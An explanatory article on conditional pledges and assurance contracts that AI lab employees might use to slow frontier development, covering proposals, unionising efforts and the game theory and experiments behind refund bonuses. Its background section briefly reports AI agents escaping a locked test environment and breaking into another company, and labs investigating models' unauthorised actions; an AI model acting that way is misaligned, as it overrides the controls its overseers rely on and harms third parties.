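# Conditional pledges and assurance contracts for AI lab employees

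## What is a conditional pledge, and what problem would it solve for AI lab employees?

A conditional pledge is a promise to act only if a stated condition is met. Since 2023, people worried about the pace of AI development have proposed that employees of frontier labs make such promises to one another. (Frontier labs are the companies that develop the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.) A signer would promise to quit, refuse certain work or speak out, but only if enough colleagues made the same promise or if the lab took a specified action.

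Suppose a researcher thinks her lab is moving too fast to keep its models under control. She expects that if she resigned, she would lose her salary and unvested stock, a colleague would take over her experiments within weeks, and the lab would carry on with one fewer cautious person in its meetings. So she stays. She thinks the lab would have to respond if several hundred of her peers stopped work on the same day, and she would gladly join them. Several hundred colleagues may be reasoning in the same way, each waiting for the others. A conditional pledge would let her commit to stopping work if enough of them do the same.

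Her reasoning depends on joint action working where a lone departure fails. *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that so few people can do top-level AI research that a company would want to negotiate if a dozen of its best threatened to walk out. A commenter on *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race*, a proposal for such a pledge on the forum LessWrong, suggested that progress may depend more on resources than on researchers, in which case a walkout would delay little. The person proposing the pledge replied that labs still need their researchers, but agreed that researchers may not be able to have a major impact for much longer.

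By 2026 many real employees were in a position like hers. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* that industry leaders increasingly thought a slowdown might become necessary, but no lab would slow down alone for fear of rivals at home and in China. In July OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into Hugging Face, another AI company. The same month more than a thousand lab employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. In September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, publicly resigned, and Isaac and Conger covered the reaction inside the labs for The New York Times in *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution*. A dozen employees told them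 that colleagues at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google were using office channels, encrypted chats and private dinners to organise around the risks of AI. Six of the reporters' sources said that some workers were urging top executives to pause. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to pause training while they investigated their models' unauthorised actions, though both were reportedly working on more powerful models. In late November *AI #196*, by the blogger thezvi, still listed new models from OpenAI and Google, alongside OpenAI's proposal for a way to measure the pace of development.

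### Peer conditions and conduct conditions

A peer condition makes a pledge binding only once a given number or share of other people, called the threshold, have made it too. The people whose signatures count towards the threshold are the participant pool. A pledge with a peer condition is an assurance contract, and it lapses if too few people sign. The LessWrong proposal is an assurance contract in which nobody has to stop work until N people at every frontier lab have signed.

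Under a conduct condition, the signer promises to act if the lab crosses a red line, meaning a stated act by the lab, or a property of its models, that she treats as grounds for action. An employee can make such a promise alone, and some probably do. The promise settles when she would act, but she would still have to act without knowing whether anyone else will join her.

If a pledge has only a peer condition, its trigger, the event that makes the promise due, is the arrival of the last signature needed. Several hundred people might then have to stop work on a day when their lab has done nothing new. Some signers would want that, because they object to the race as a whole. Someone who objects to a particular step would rather join the peer condition to a red-line condition with "and", as in "if at least 300 of us have signed, and the lab trains a model without the safeguards it promised,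 we stop." Once enough people have signed, they have a standing commitment that may go unused for months or years, and managers who know about it have a reason not to cross the line. Joining the conditions with "or" protects signers much less, because a signer could have to act after a red-line breach even if only six other people had signed.

The two conditions can also span companies. *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* describes an imagined dispute in which OpenAI's leaders tell researchers to switch to a model design that is harder for people to monitor. The staff object, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, answers that Anthropic will otherwise build it first and beat them. The OpenAI organisers then ask their friends at Anthropic whether they would strike if Anthropic built it. If they say yes, Altman's argument is much weaker, and OpenAI's staff can refuse because their peers have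 promised to strike if Anthropic goes ahead.

### Acting if others act, and letting others act

Whether a pledge would help the researcher depends on how she ranks the outcomes. Suppose she would most like to stop work together with several hundred peers, would rather nobody stop than stop alone, and doubts that the others will act. She then faces an assurance problem, because she wants to stop if they do and only that doubt holds her back. Under an assurance contract, she has no obligation unless enough people sign. If the threshold is never reached, she keeps her job, provided that her signature has stayed secret or her employer tolerates it. If it is reached, she is committed only to stopping work alongside the other signers, which she already wanted to do.

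Another employee may be just as worried but rank the outcomes differently. He would most like several hundred others to walk out while he stays, keeps his stock and benefits from the safer world they bring about. This is a free-rider problem, and a pledge helps far less with it. He has little reason to sign if he expects the others to reach the threshold anyway, and if he does sign, he has a reason to break his word on the day. The threshold puts pressure on him only if he is a pivotal signer, a person whose participation decides whether the joint action succeeds. In a pool of thousands, he can usually tell himself that he isn't pivotal.

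The two people differ in whether they would stop if everybody else already had. Axios called the competition between labs a prisoner's dilemma. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, which makes it a free-rider problem. But Axios also reported that everyone may be safer if all labs slow down and that a lab slowing alone risks defeat. Those facts fit an assurance problem equally well, because they don't show what a lab would do once its rivals had actually stopped.

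Some signers of the July letter attached remarks that suggest an assurance problem. GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied them in *Pacing the Frontier*. Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic wrote, "We can't do this unless everyone does." Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no individual actor was willing to stop unilaterally and that survival required coordination. These remarks are fairly weak evidence that a pledge addresses a real obstacle, because the signers were mostly writing about companies and countries, where the burden of slowing down falls on an organisation, and because saying that one would cooperate if everybody else did requires no sacrifice.

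The same person can have either problem, depending on the pledged action, which is whatever the signers promise to do after the trigger. The researcher may be sincerely willing to refuse one project for a fortnight if 300 colleagues do the same. But if the pledge requires her to resign and give up stock worth several years' pay, she may prefer that her colleagues resign without her. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *What if AI safety employees unionised* struggled to imagine a large fraction of lab staff giving up unvested stock, and making the pledge conditional on colleagues joining doesn't reduce that loss.

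Some employees would not change their position even if their peers promised to join them. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic signed the July letter but said he did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Others believe that their own work makes the technology safer and that a walkout would therefore do harm. If most of a lab's staff think this way, a low number of signatures reflects ordinary disagreement, and a pledge would not reveal a hidden majority.

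### Common knowledge

Suppose that 400 people at a lab would each stop work if 300 others did. That is more than enough people, but nothing happens as long as each knows only what she herself would do. If someone runs an anonymous survey and sends the result privately to each of them, everyone knows that there are 400, but no one can be sure who else has read the message or believed it. If someone instead reads the result aloud at a meeting that they all attend, each person hears it and sees the others hear it. Economists and philosophers call a fact common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Common knowledge matters for joint action because each person has to predict what her colleagues will do, while they are trying to predict what she and the rest will do.

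The messages Isaac and Conger quoted after Coxon's resignation describe a shift of this sort. "It's what we've all been saying," one Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat. "It's just public-facing now." Members of that chat already knew they shared the worry, but an engineer at Google or a manager outside the chat could not have been sure of it. Connor Leahy, US director of ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies for AI regulation, told the reporters that people had long kept quiet in public because they feared looking alarmist. This fear can keep a widely held opinion hidden, since each person's silence gives others a reason to stay silent.

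Two signers of the July letter said its purpose was to create common knowledge. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, wrote that coordination becomes possible once people at the labs in the United States and China see that all the others also think a slowdown is needed.

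Klingner's version requires more than the letter could provide. The letter's signers agreed that tools for pacing AI should exist but disagreed about much else. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, wrote that he was afraid of every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Dylan Moore, also at OpenAI, wanted the United States to keep its lead and avoid slowing while competitors advanced. Their signatures count equally, so someone who reads the 1,171 names on the letter's website learns that concern is widespread, but almost nothing about how many signers would stop work, for how long, or alongside whom. A pledge would make that information public. Its organisers would also have to announce that the threshold had been met in a way that showed every signer that the others had heard, because a signer who learns this privately may still wonder whether the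 rest know.

### Letters, resignations and company promises

*Pacing the Frontier* states what its signers believe, as an open letter does, and asks others to act, as a petition does, but its signers promised nothing about their own conduct. The Decoder, in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, pointed out that the text does not call for a stop or a pause. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed it, and Altman said, according to Axios, that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Employees could therefore sign alongside their bosses, which they could hardly expect to do with a promise to stop work. Even so, 267 of the 1,134 signers in akrolsmir's copy, nearly a quarter, withheld their names.

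*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race* argues that a pledge makes a stronger statement than a letter even if it never takes effect, because its signers say they are willing to make a personal sacrifice. This holds only to the extent that signers think the pledge might take effect. The paper's provisional list of labs includes Alibaba and DeepSeek in China as well as the large American companies. Someone who sees no hope of collecting enough signatures at all of these labs can sign the pledge at little more risk than signing a letter, and outsiders may discount her signature accordingly.

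An individual resignation, by contrast, takes effect at once, whatever anyone else does, and nobody can doubt that the person meant it. It can also reach a large audience. Coxon's post drew more than 150 million views, according to The Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development*. But a person can do it only once. Another participant in the *What if AI safety employees unionised* discussion compared resigning to a nuclear bomb, because an employee who leaves loses all bargaining power with the employer. People who have signed a pledge still work at the lab, and the lab still has something to lose by ignoring them. Individual resignations may also make later joint action harder. If the most worried people leave one by one, the staff who remain are less worried on average, and fewer of them would sign.

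Companies can make conditional promises too. According to a Bloomberg report relayed by The Free Press Journal, Altman told OpenAI's staff in September that the company might slow its development, possibly in coordination with other labs. This resembles a peer condition in which the peers are companies, although Altman only raised the possibility and did not commit OpenAI to it. Executives can also withdraw such a promise, whereas a pledge among employees would stand whatever the executives later decided. An agreement between competitors to slow down may also break antitrust law, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress for guidance on this question. *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* argues that negotiations between unions attract less antitrust scrutiny than negotiations between companies, so workers could make deals to slow research even when executives can't. It is much less clear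 that this would protect an informal list of signers at rival firms who belong to no union.

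## Who has proposed such pledges for AI labs, and on what terms?

Around the end of 2023, a writer on LessWrong called on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the other leading labs to shut down, and claimed that even their staff would be better off. A commenter replied that the labs might be staying open either because most people there disagreed with the claim, or because most agreed but had found no way to act together. For the second case, the commenter suggested offering a contract to the engineers at specific major labs. The signers would all quit if at least 90% of the engineers at each of those labs signed by the end of 2024. Otherwise, each signer would get $500.

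This is a dominant assurance contract, which pays the people who signed if too few others join them. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, proposed these contracts as a way for private entrepreneurs to supply public goods like street lighting, which benefit people whether or not they have paid. The payment gives someone who expects the contract to fail a reason to sign anyway, though $500 is very little compared with the salary and stock an engineer would lose if it succeeded.

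The commenter wrote only a few paragraphs and left most of the terms open. It is unclear who would fund the organiser's payouts, which would total $1 million if 2,000 engineers signed and a single lab fell short of 90%. The contract sets no minimum time away from the field, so an engineer could quit one lab and join a rival the next week without breaking her promise. The commenter also didn't say how an organiser would check who is an engineer, or whether signers' names would stay secret.

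The threshold is also so high that slightly more than a tenth of the engineers at any one lab could block the whole contract by doing nothing. The commenter described a scenario in which many would. In it, Meta's engineers aren't worried about safety and never sign. DeepMind's engineers think their lab is more responsible than Meta, so they feel it would be wrong to quit and leave the field to Meta. OpenAI's engineers feel the same way about DeepMind and Meta, and Anthropic's about all three. Requiring 90% at each lab solves part of this problem, because nobody at Anthropic would have to quit unless nearly everybody at OpenAI and DeepMind quit too. But if the contract covers Meta, the threshold can't be met, and if it leaves Meta out, DeepMind's engineers still have their original reason to stay.

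The commenter also sketched a version for whole companies, structured as an investment round. If too few signed, the safety-conscious organisations that had been willing to sign would keep the money.

### Leaving capabilities work for K months

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race*, the LessWrong proposal of May 2026, asks for much less than a mass resignation and is far more detailed. Its author took inspiration from synthetic biologists who voluntarily stopped working towards mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules) because they could not rule out a catastrophe. The author was not in a position to lead a similar effort in AI and offered the design to anyone who wanted to take it up.

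The project would begin by surveying lab employees on whether they would publicly sign any version of a conditional pledge and, if not, what stopped them. The organisers would build a website to collect signatures only if some version seemed likely to attract enough people. Researchers have already answered surveys about their beliefs. In a 2023 survey by AI Impacts, for example, 73% of respondents expressed substantial or extreme concern about AI-enabled bioweapons and about AI helping authoritarian governments control their populations.

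In the draft wording, each signer promises to walk away from work on advancing AI models for at least K months if at least N employees at each frontier lab sign. The author left both numbers open. The provisional list of labs is OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. "Walking away" covers anything other than advancing AI capabilities. A signer could take a holiday, a sabbatical or unpaid leave, walk out against company policy, or keep coming to the office but work only on safety. A signer who was fired for walking out would still have kept the promise.

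Signers would give their real names, and the website would check that they worked at one of the labs. It would keep the names confidential and publish them only if the threshold was met at every lab. In the meantime, it would show a running count for each lab, identified by a letter instead of its name, such as 27 people at "Org. A" and 98 at "Org B". The public could see how much support the pledge had, and signers could make plans when the trigger was close.

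Some signers might plan to withdraw. The author thinks signers should probably be able to revoke a pledge if their circumstances change, and that they should revoke it if they leave the lab where they signed. But the author set no cut-off for withdrawals before the count reaches N. The least committed signers could therefore see the count approaching N, realize they may soon have to stop work, and take their names off just as their signatures start to matter.

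The author argues that the project would be useful even if nobody stopped work. The survey would identify what holds researchers back, and AI safety organisations could try to remove those barriers. A large number of signatures would show governments that the concern was serious. If few people signed, or the survey found no version that people would accept, that would be evidence that researchers are reluctant to act, and so an argument against letting the industry regulate itself.

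A high count and a low count are both supposed to strengthen the case for government action, which is a little convenient. A low count could also mean that most employees never heard about the pledge, didn't trust the website, or weren't very worried. A lab that opposed regulation would certainly choose the last explanation. The survey question about why people would decline would help separate these explanations, but only if employees who distrust the website are willing to trust the survey.

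That trust would be hard to earn, because the author had not found a way to check where people work without putting them at risk. The organisers would have to confirm that survey respondents were lab employees without alerting their employers or connecting the answers to individuals. They would have to do the same for signers, and also record which lab each one worked for. The author had some thoughts about this but "no real solutions", and doubted that anyone could authenticate a work email address with zero risk. The author also had not solved how to reach enough employees with the survey. In the United States the survey would probably need approval from an institutional review board, a committee that examines the ethics of research on human subjects, so the organisers would first have to find a partner that has one, such as a university or think tank. The author also expected some people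 to refuse for reasons that better software wouldn't fix, such as the risk of losing a work visa or attracting the attention of the Chinese government, and asked readers whether a version without the Chinese labs would still be worthwhile.

One reader doubted, as described above, that progress depends on researchers at all, and wanted a stronger pledge that would commit signers to work on safety, ideally by making sure people can interpret how models reason. The reader also tried to estimate how long a pause could last. On an index that combines many tests of AI ability, the labs the reader considered untrustworthy were two to five months behind the leader, so a year-long pause would need people from xAI to take part. The author agreed that the second tier was close behind and pointed out that xAI and Meta were already on the list.

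If the reader's estimate is roughly right, the organisers can't choose K without also deciding which labs to include. A pledge covering only the leading labs could last a few months before the others caught up, while one covering all seven could last longer. But with all seven included, any lab with fewer than N signers would prevent everyone else from acting.

### Promising to strike over one practice

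Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, proposed a narrower promise in November 2026. In his example, OpenAI's staff refuse to build a looped transformer, the hard-to-monitor design mentioned earlier, after Anthropic's staff say they would strike if Anthropic built one. The promise covers a single practice at the employees' own company, so they have a good chance of noticing if the company breaks the rule. If the arrangement succeeds, nobody at Anthropic has to strike, whereas success under the May 2026 pledge means hundreds of people stop their usual work for months.

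Alexander didn't specify a number of signers. He doubts that AI researchers need an officially recognised union, which in the United States usually requires a majority in a secret ballot. American labour law also protects "concerted activity", which he describes as two or more workers doing anything that looks vaguely like labour activism. He suggests that employees who dislike the word "union" could call their group the "OpenAI Research Council". By his account, a company can't fire people for belonging to such a group, planning demands together or striking over their working conditions. But it can hire replacements during a strike and then let the strikers go because others are doing their jobs.

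Strikers lose their protection against firing if their demand has nothing to do with working conditions. Alexander thinks many safety demands do relate to working conditions, such as those about protecting whistleblowers or staffing safety teams. He recommends starting with demands about AI systems that improve themselves, because these systems would also automate researchers' jobs, so colleagues who don't worry about safety might join in. He concedes that the looped-transformer deal may be only borderline legal, partly because the law might treat it differently if Altman and Amodei had quietly arranged it between them. He would still welcome the attempt, because artificial general intelligence might arrive before a court case ended, though employees who could lose their jobs may worry more about the legal risk.

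Alexander still sees the scarcity of top researchers as their main protection. He says good ones are worth tens of millions of dollars each, and firing dozens of them for striking would be a public relations disaster. But he also reports that OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October after accusing them of leaking information about its experiments with looped transformers. He says the accusations now seem to be false and presents the case as a reason to organise. The case also suggests that scarcity doesn't protect researchers when a company can single out two or three at a time, so a group large enough to count legally may still be much too small to be safe.

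Alexander acknowledges that Meta or DeepSeek could build the looped transformer even if staff at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed not to. He hopes that such a deal would give the rest of the industry a standard to adopt, or give governments a starting point. He imagines an extreme case in which two unions negotiate the beginnings of a pause and force it on their companies, and a government then makes it part of an international agreement. He gives no example of this happening in another industry.

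Alexander also describes how employees at a single lab could use conditional promises. In September, companies made safety commitments, including promises to bring in independent evaluators with the same access as employees. Organised staff could threaten to investigate or protest if their company broke such a commitment. He argues that executives might even want this, because nobody inside a company can currently enforce its promises and outsiders have little reason to believe them.

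### Groups that are already organising

Alexander directs interested employees to people connected with the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the coalition on social media in September 2026, two days after Coxon's resignation. She addressed people wondering whether to leave too, and encouraged those who remained to ask "how to use your leverage in staying". According to The Irish Times, the coalition began as a small, informal project to create stronger safeguards and help workers collectively hold companies to their safety commitments. Alexander wrote that by November it was supporting interested employees and investigating what else it could do.

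Neither account mentions a threshold or promises between members, so the coalition seems to be a support network rather than an assurance contract. It might still be a good host for one. The pledge proposed in May 2026 needed an organisation to run it, and a group that employees already confide in would reach them more easily than someone they don't know.

For employees who want to quit or blow the whistle, Alexander recommends Psst, a non-profit that gives legal advice to concerned tech workers. One option he mentions, which an employee can take alone, is threatening to quit unless the company makes a particular change.

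Staff at Google DeepMind in the UK have come closer to making an actual threat. Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* describes their May 2026 vote to unionise, the first at a frontier AI company. They wanted Google to promise not to develop technology whose main purpose is to harm people, to set up an independent ethics body, and to let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. If Google refused, they were considering "research strikes", in which staff would withhold work likely to improve products such as Gemini significantly, but carry on with minor updates so that managers wouldn't notice.

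The strikes would be conditional on Google's refusal, regardless of what anyone at another lab does. This is weaker than a pledge, since the staff said only that they were considering strikes. Secrecy would protect the strikers, but if managers can't tell who is striking, colleagues may not be able to either, so each striker would have to trust that the others were taking part.

By December the union was preparing for an election that would decide whether it could negotiate for all 1,200 employees at DeepMind's London office. Steinhorn (2026) spoke to two supporters for *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, who hoped that more than half of the office would vote. They wanted a collective agreement that would let staff refuse certain projects for ethical reasons, especially technology for automated killing. Under such an agreement, an employee could refuse this work without first finding out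 how many colleagues would join her.

Some executives have made a looser offer on behalf of their companies. In September, for example, Altman told OpenAI's staff that he was willing to slow down alongside rival labs.

### The terms compared

Of the four schemes below, only the $500 contract sets a specific number as its threshold. None of them penalizes people who break their commitments.

| Scheme | Participant pool | Threshold | Red line | Pledged action | Duration | Safeguards |
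|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 contract, around the end of 2023 | Engineers at specific major labs | 90% at each lab by the end of 2024 | None | Quit | Not stated | $500 for each signer if the contract fails |
| LessWrong pledge, May 2026 | Employees of seven named labs | N people at each lab | None | Stop work on advancing AI models | At least K months | Names confidential until the trigger; signers can withdraw |
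| DeepMind research strikes, May 2026 (under consideration, not promised) | Unionising staff in the UK | None stated | Google refuses the staff's demands | Hold back work that would significantly improve core products | Not stated | Strikers continue minor work to avoid detection |
| Cross-lab strike, November 2026 | Organised staff at two or more labs | No number; each group must agree | The employer adopts a disputed practice, such as looped transformers | Strike | Not stated | US labour law in some cases; researchers are hard to replace |

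## How does an assurance contract work, and what changes when people pledge actions instead of money?

All four schemes rely on people who would not act alone but are willing to act once enough colleagues have promised to join them. Economists have studied this problem since at least the 1960s, usually in cases where people contribute money, such as neighbours who want a streetlight or a town that needs a dike. Much of what they found depends on someone being able to collect and hold the money, which can't be done in the same way with a resignation.

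Suppose, for example, that a lab has n = 1,000 employees and will drop a dangerous project if at least k = 300 of them stop work. Every employee, including those who keep working, would pay B = $100,000 for that outcome. Stopping work costs each participant c = $40,000 in lost pay and damaged prospects if enough colleagues join, and C = $150,000 if too few do, because the lab can easily fire a small group. Signing a pledge costs s = $1,000, mostly because a manager might find out. These figures are invented, and real employees would differ a great deal.

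### Without a pledge

An employee's best choice depends on how many of the other 999 stop work. If fewer than 299 do, the action fails even if she joins, and joining would lose her $150,000. If exactly 299 do, her joining makes the action succeed and leaves her $60,000 better off (B − c). If 300 or more do, the action succeeds without her, and she gets $100,000 by continuing to work or $60,000 by joining.

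This leaves two possible equilibria, or situations in which nobody would gain by changing her own choice. Either nobody stops work or exactly 300 people do. The second is hard to reach because something has to settle which 300 take part, and each of them would rather be among the other 700. An employee also can't count on being the person who brings the total to 300. If each of her colleagues has a 30% chance of stopping work, the chance that exactly 299 do is only about 3%.

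The researcher described at the start has a different problem, because she wants to join if the others do. Suppose she would be so ashamed of staying behind that a successful walkout would be worth nothing to her unless she joined it. Joining would then mean a gain of $60,000 if enough colleagues join too and a loss of $150,000 if they don't, so she should stop work only if she is more than 71% sure that enough of them will. If everybody at the lab feels as she does but is only 60% sure, nobody stops work.

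### What a refund changes

Assuming for now that signers always do what they promised, an assurance contract removes the $150,000 loss. If too few people sign, nobody stops work, and each signer loses only the $1,000 cost of signing. The researcher should now sign if she thinks there is more than a 1.7% chance (s divided by B − c) that enough others will. This drop in the threshold, from 71% to 1.7%, is a strong argument for a pledge and the main theoretical one.

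The free rider's position hardly changes. If 300 others are going to sign anyway, he is $41,000 better off by not signing.

Nobody signing also remains an equilibrium when contributions are refunded. In *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods*, Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984) analysed goods that a group gets either in full or not at all, depending on whether enough members each make a fixed contribution. They compared a version in which contributors lose their money if too few people contribute with one in which they get it back. Every equilibrium without the refund is still an equilibrium with it, and the refund adds new ones.

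In the example, if signing were free, any number of signers from 0 to 298 would be an equilibrium. One more signature wouldn't bring the total to 300, and people who had already signed would lose nothing by staying on the list. If signing costs $1,000, people on a list that is going to fail would be better off not signing, so the only equilibria are that nobody signs or that exactly 300 people do.

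Palfrey and Rosenthal also considered equilibria in which each person contributes with some probability. For each such equilibrium without a refund, they found a matching one with a refund in which more people contribute on average. But these equilibria disappear as the group becomes large, so the result is of little help to a lab with thousands of employees.

Tabarrok illustrates the same difficulty with a town that needs a dike. The mayor asks volunteers to meet at the town hall and promises to start work only if enough of them come. This stops anyone from wasting effort on a dike that is too low, but people can still stay at home and let others build it. The mayor then announces that work will start only if everyone in town agrees to help. Now nobody can free ride, and everyone helping is an equilibrium. But a town of 25 people has more than 33 million equilibria, and only this one produces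 a dike. Tabarrok then adds the small effort of walking to the town hall, which leaves only two equilibria, one where everybody goes and one where nobody does. A resident who expects the others to stay at home will stay at home too, and because work can't start without her, the others then have no reason to go.

*Provision of Public Goods* (Bagnoli and Lipman, 1989) gives a more optimistic result. In its model, people contribute any amount they like, and everyone gets a refund if the total falls short. Suppose a streetlight costs $1 and is worth 60 cents to each of two neighbours. Both giving nothing is an equilibrium, because neither would pay the whole dollar. But neither has a good reason to offer more than 60 cents. Once each neighbour realizes this about the other, she knows the light needs at least 40 cents from her. She has no reason to offer less, because she would get her money back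 if the total fell short. Bagnoli and Lipman proved that people who reason this way will pay for the light if it is worth more to them in total than it costs.

This argument doesn't work for a pledge that needs 300 signers out of 1,000. It rules out offers that could never be a person's best choice, but refusing to sign is the best choice whenever 300 other people have signed. The neighbours can also raise their offers a few cents at a time until the total is high enough, whereas an employee can only stop working or keep working. Bagnoli and Lipman also assume that everybody knows how much the light is worth to everybody else. They warn that people who don't know this may contribute too little, although a little uncertainty shouldn't matter much for a single streetlight.

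Refunds seem to help in practice when people are giving money. *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving* (List and Lucking-Reiley, 2002) reports an experiment that varied the terms of a university fundraising appeal to 3,000 households. Promising a refund increased donations, as Bagnoli and Lipman's theory predicts.

### Paying the signers if the contract fails

Tabarrok designed the dominant assurance contract to get rid of the equilibrium in which nobody signs. If fewer than k people sign, each signer receives a payment F. If at least k sign, each signer pays a price, which the entrepreneur offering the contract uses to provide the public good. In a walkout, each signer bears the cost c instead of paying a price. The table gives an employee's payoffs under each arrangement, where "join" means stopping work in the top row and signing in the next two.

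| Her choice | Fewer than 299 colleagues join | Exactly 299 join | 300 or more join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop work without a pledge | −C = −$150,000 | B − c = $60,000 | B − c = $60,000 |
| Sign an enforceable pledge | −s = −$1,000 | B − c − s = $59,000 | B − c − s = $59,000 |
| Sign an enforceable pledge with a failure payment | F − s | B − c − s = $59,000 | B − c − s = $59,000 |
| Stay out | 0 | 0 | B = $100,000 |

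If F is larger than s, an employee who expects the pledge to fail profits by signing it. Nobody signing is therefore no longer an equilibrium, and a total of 150 or 250 signatures isn't one either, because the next person would still gain by signing. Only a total of exactly 300 is stable, and then the pledge succeeds and the sponsor owes nothing. Tabarrok compares this to a promise to repay bank depositors in full, which stops them from rushing to withdraw their money, so nobody has to make good on the promise.

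Tabarrok called the contract dominant because signing can be the best choice whatever the others do. This is true only if everyone must sign (k = n). With a threshold of 300 out of 1,000, the right-hand column of the table still applies, and an employee who expects 300 others to sign does better by staying out. *Making Markets Work Better* (Cato Unbound, 2017), a popular account of the contract, avoids this problem with an example in which all ten people must pay $80 each for something worth $100 to each of them.

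If a pledge at a lab with 1,000 employees needed all of them to sign, any one of them could block it. In a LessWrong discussion, *The economics of the asteroid deflection problem*, a commenter said they would hate to see the planet's defence depend on such a contract, because somebody would refuse to pay for some obscure reason, such as worshipping the asteroid. Many people at an AI lab have much better reasons to refuse.

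Success also becomes less certain when each person knows only how much they value the good themselves. Tabarrok worked through a case in which these values are spread evenly between zero and some maximum and the good costs nothing to produce. The most profitable contract for the entrepreneur then requires about half the group to sign, and it fails half the time. Another LessWrong post, *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, makes a related argument that these contracts are unlikely to raise much money in realistic conditions, where it is hard to identify many people who value the good above some minimum. The signers of the July letter held very different views about a slowdown, so an organiser at a lab would find such people especially hard to identify.

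### The $500 contract

The dominant assurance contract proposed for AI engineers around the end of 2023 offered each signer $500 unless 90% of the engineers at every listed lab signed. With three labs of 1,000 engineers each, the sponsor would owe the most if everyone signed at two labs and 899 people signed at the third, one short of the threshold. That would be 2,899 payments, or $1,449,500. If the 90% applied to all 3,000 engineers as a single pool, a failed contract could have at most 2,699 signers, and the sponsor would owe at most $1,349,500.

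A wealthy donor could afford either amount, but the sponsor would have to be a donor because this contract gives them no way to make a profit. Tabarrok's entrepreneur collects a payment from every signer when the contract succeeds, which makes up for the risk of paying out when it fails. Engineers who quit give up a great deal, but none of it goes to the sponsor.

The larger problem is that people might sign only to collect the payment. Quitting costs far more than stopping work for a while, so suppose c is $1 million in salary and stock for this contract, while B is still $100,000. In Tabarrok's model, if success costs the signers more than it is worth to them, exactly k − 1 people sign in equilibrium and collect the payment. In a single pool, 2,699 engineers would each take $500, and nobody would be willing to become the 2,700th.

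Real engineers couldn't coordinate so precisely, so each would have to guess. An engineer who thinks her signature won't affect the result gains $500 if the contract fails and loses $1 million if it succeeds. If signing itself has no downside, she should sign if she puts the chance of success below about 1 in 2,000. If she thinks the chance is even 1%, her expected loss is $10,000 and her expected payment is only $495. So the $500 attracts people who are nearly certain the contract will fail, but it does almost nothing to persuade someone who thinks it might succeed and is hesitating over the cost.

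The cost of signing weakens the offer further. If signing costs $1,000, as in the example, a $500 payment doesn't cover it, and nobody signing is again an equilibrium. The payment would still be worthwhile only to people with little to fear from being discovered, such as engineers who already plan to leave, and to people who don't intend to keep the promise.

These insincere signers would do some harm even if the contract failed as they expected. The organisers of a plain pledge with 2,000 signatures can tell a government that 2,000 engineers were willing to quit, but if the signatures were on the $500 contract, a lab can reply that the engineers wanted the money. Another commenter on *the economics of the asteroid deflection problem* warned that people with no interest in the public good might sign hoping to get the bonus, and might even try to sabotage the contract.

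An organiser collecting money can screen for sincerity to some degree. Liu, Li and Swallow (2020), in *Supporting Private Provision of Ecosystem Services Through Assurance Contracts in Environmental Markets*, tested failure payments restricted to contributors who met a qualifying condition, in the laboratory and in a small field trial. Such a condition could be a minimum deposit, which a person would lose if the contract unexpectedly succeeded. A signed promise to quit involves no deposit, and an insincere signer can stay in her job even if the contract unexpectedly succeeds.

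### Experiments with refund bonuses

Economists have tested failure payments, which they usually call refund bonuses, in the laboratory. In *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses*, Cason and Zubrickas (2017) paid contributors a bonus proportional to their offers. In theory, the group should then always raise enough, as long as the bonuses don't add up to more than the project's net value. Participants responded to the bonus in the direction the theory predicts but deviated from it systematically, in a pattern that fits people who usually pick the better option and sometimes make mistakes. According to Cato Unbound, the bonuses increased the provision of public goods.

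Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, used a setting closer to an online campaign. They put students at Purdue University in groups of ten and gave each group two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars for a project. Each student privately learned what the project would be worth to her, between 20 and 100 experimental dollars. Students could see one another's contributions as they arrived and add to their own at any time, but they couldn't withdraw anything. The project was always worth far more to the group than it cost.

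Without a bonus, the groups funded 43.5% of projects. With a bonus of 20% on all contributions, they funded 60.5%. When the bonus applied only to contributions made in the first minute, they funded 67.0%, although the gap between the two bonus schemes was too small to rule out chance. Unsuccessful groups fell an average of 86 experimental dollars short without a bonus, but only 29 short with the 20% bonus. This fits the theory well, because the bonus is meant to prevent the outcome in which hardly anyone contributes.

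The bonus didn't solve the problem of who pays last. In 94% of campaigns with the full 20% bonus, the total reached a point at which a single student could have profited by paying the rest. More than a third of those campaigns must still have failed, given how few were funded. Students increasingly waited until the last few seconds, hoping someone else would pay, and success rates fell as the sessions went on. Paying the bonus only for early contributions reduced the waiting. By the halfway point, groups with the early bonus had raised 234 of the 300 on average, compared with about 165 in the other groups.

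In practice, sponsors pay the refund bonus about a third of the time, though in theory they never do, according to Foresight Institute's *Dominant Assurance Contracts*, a summary of a talk on the research.

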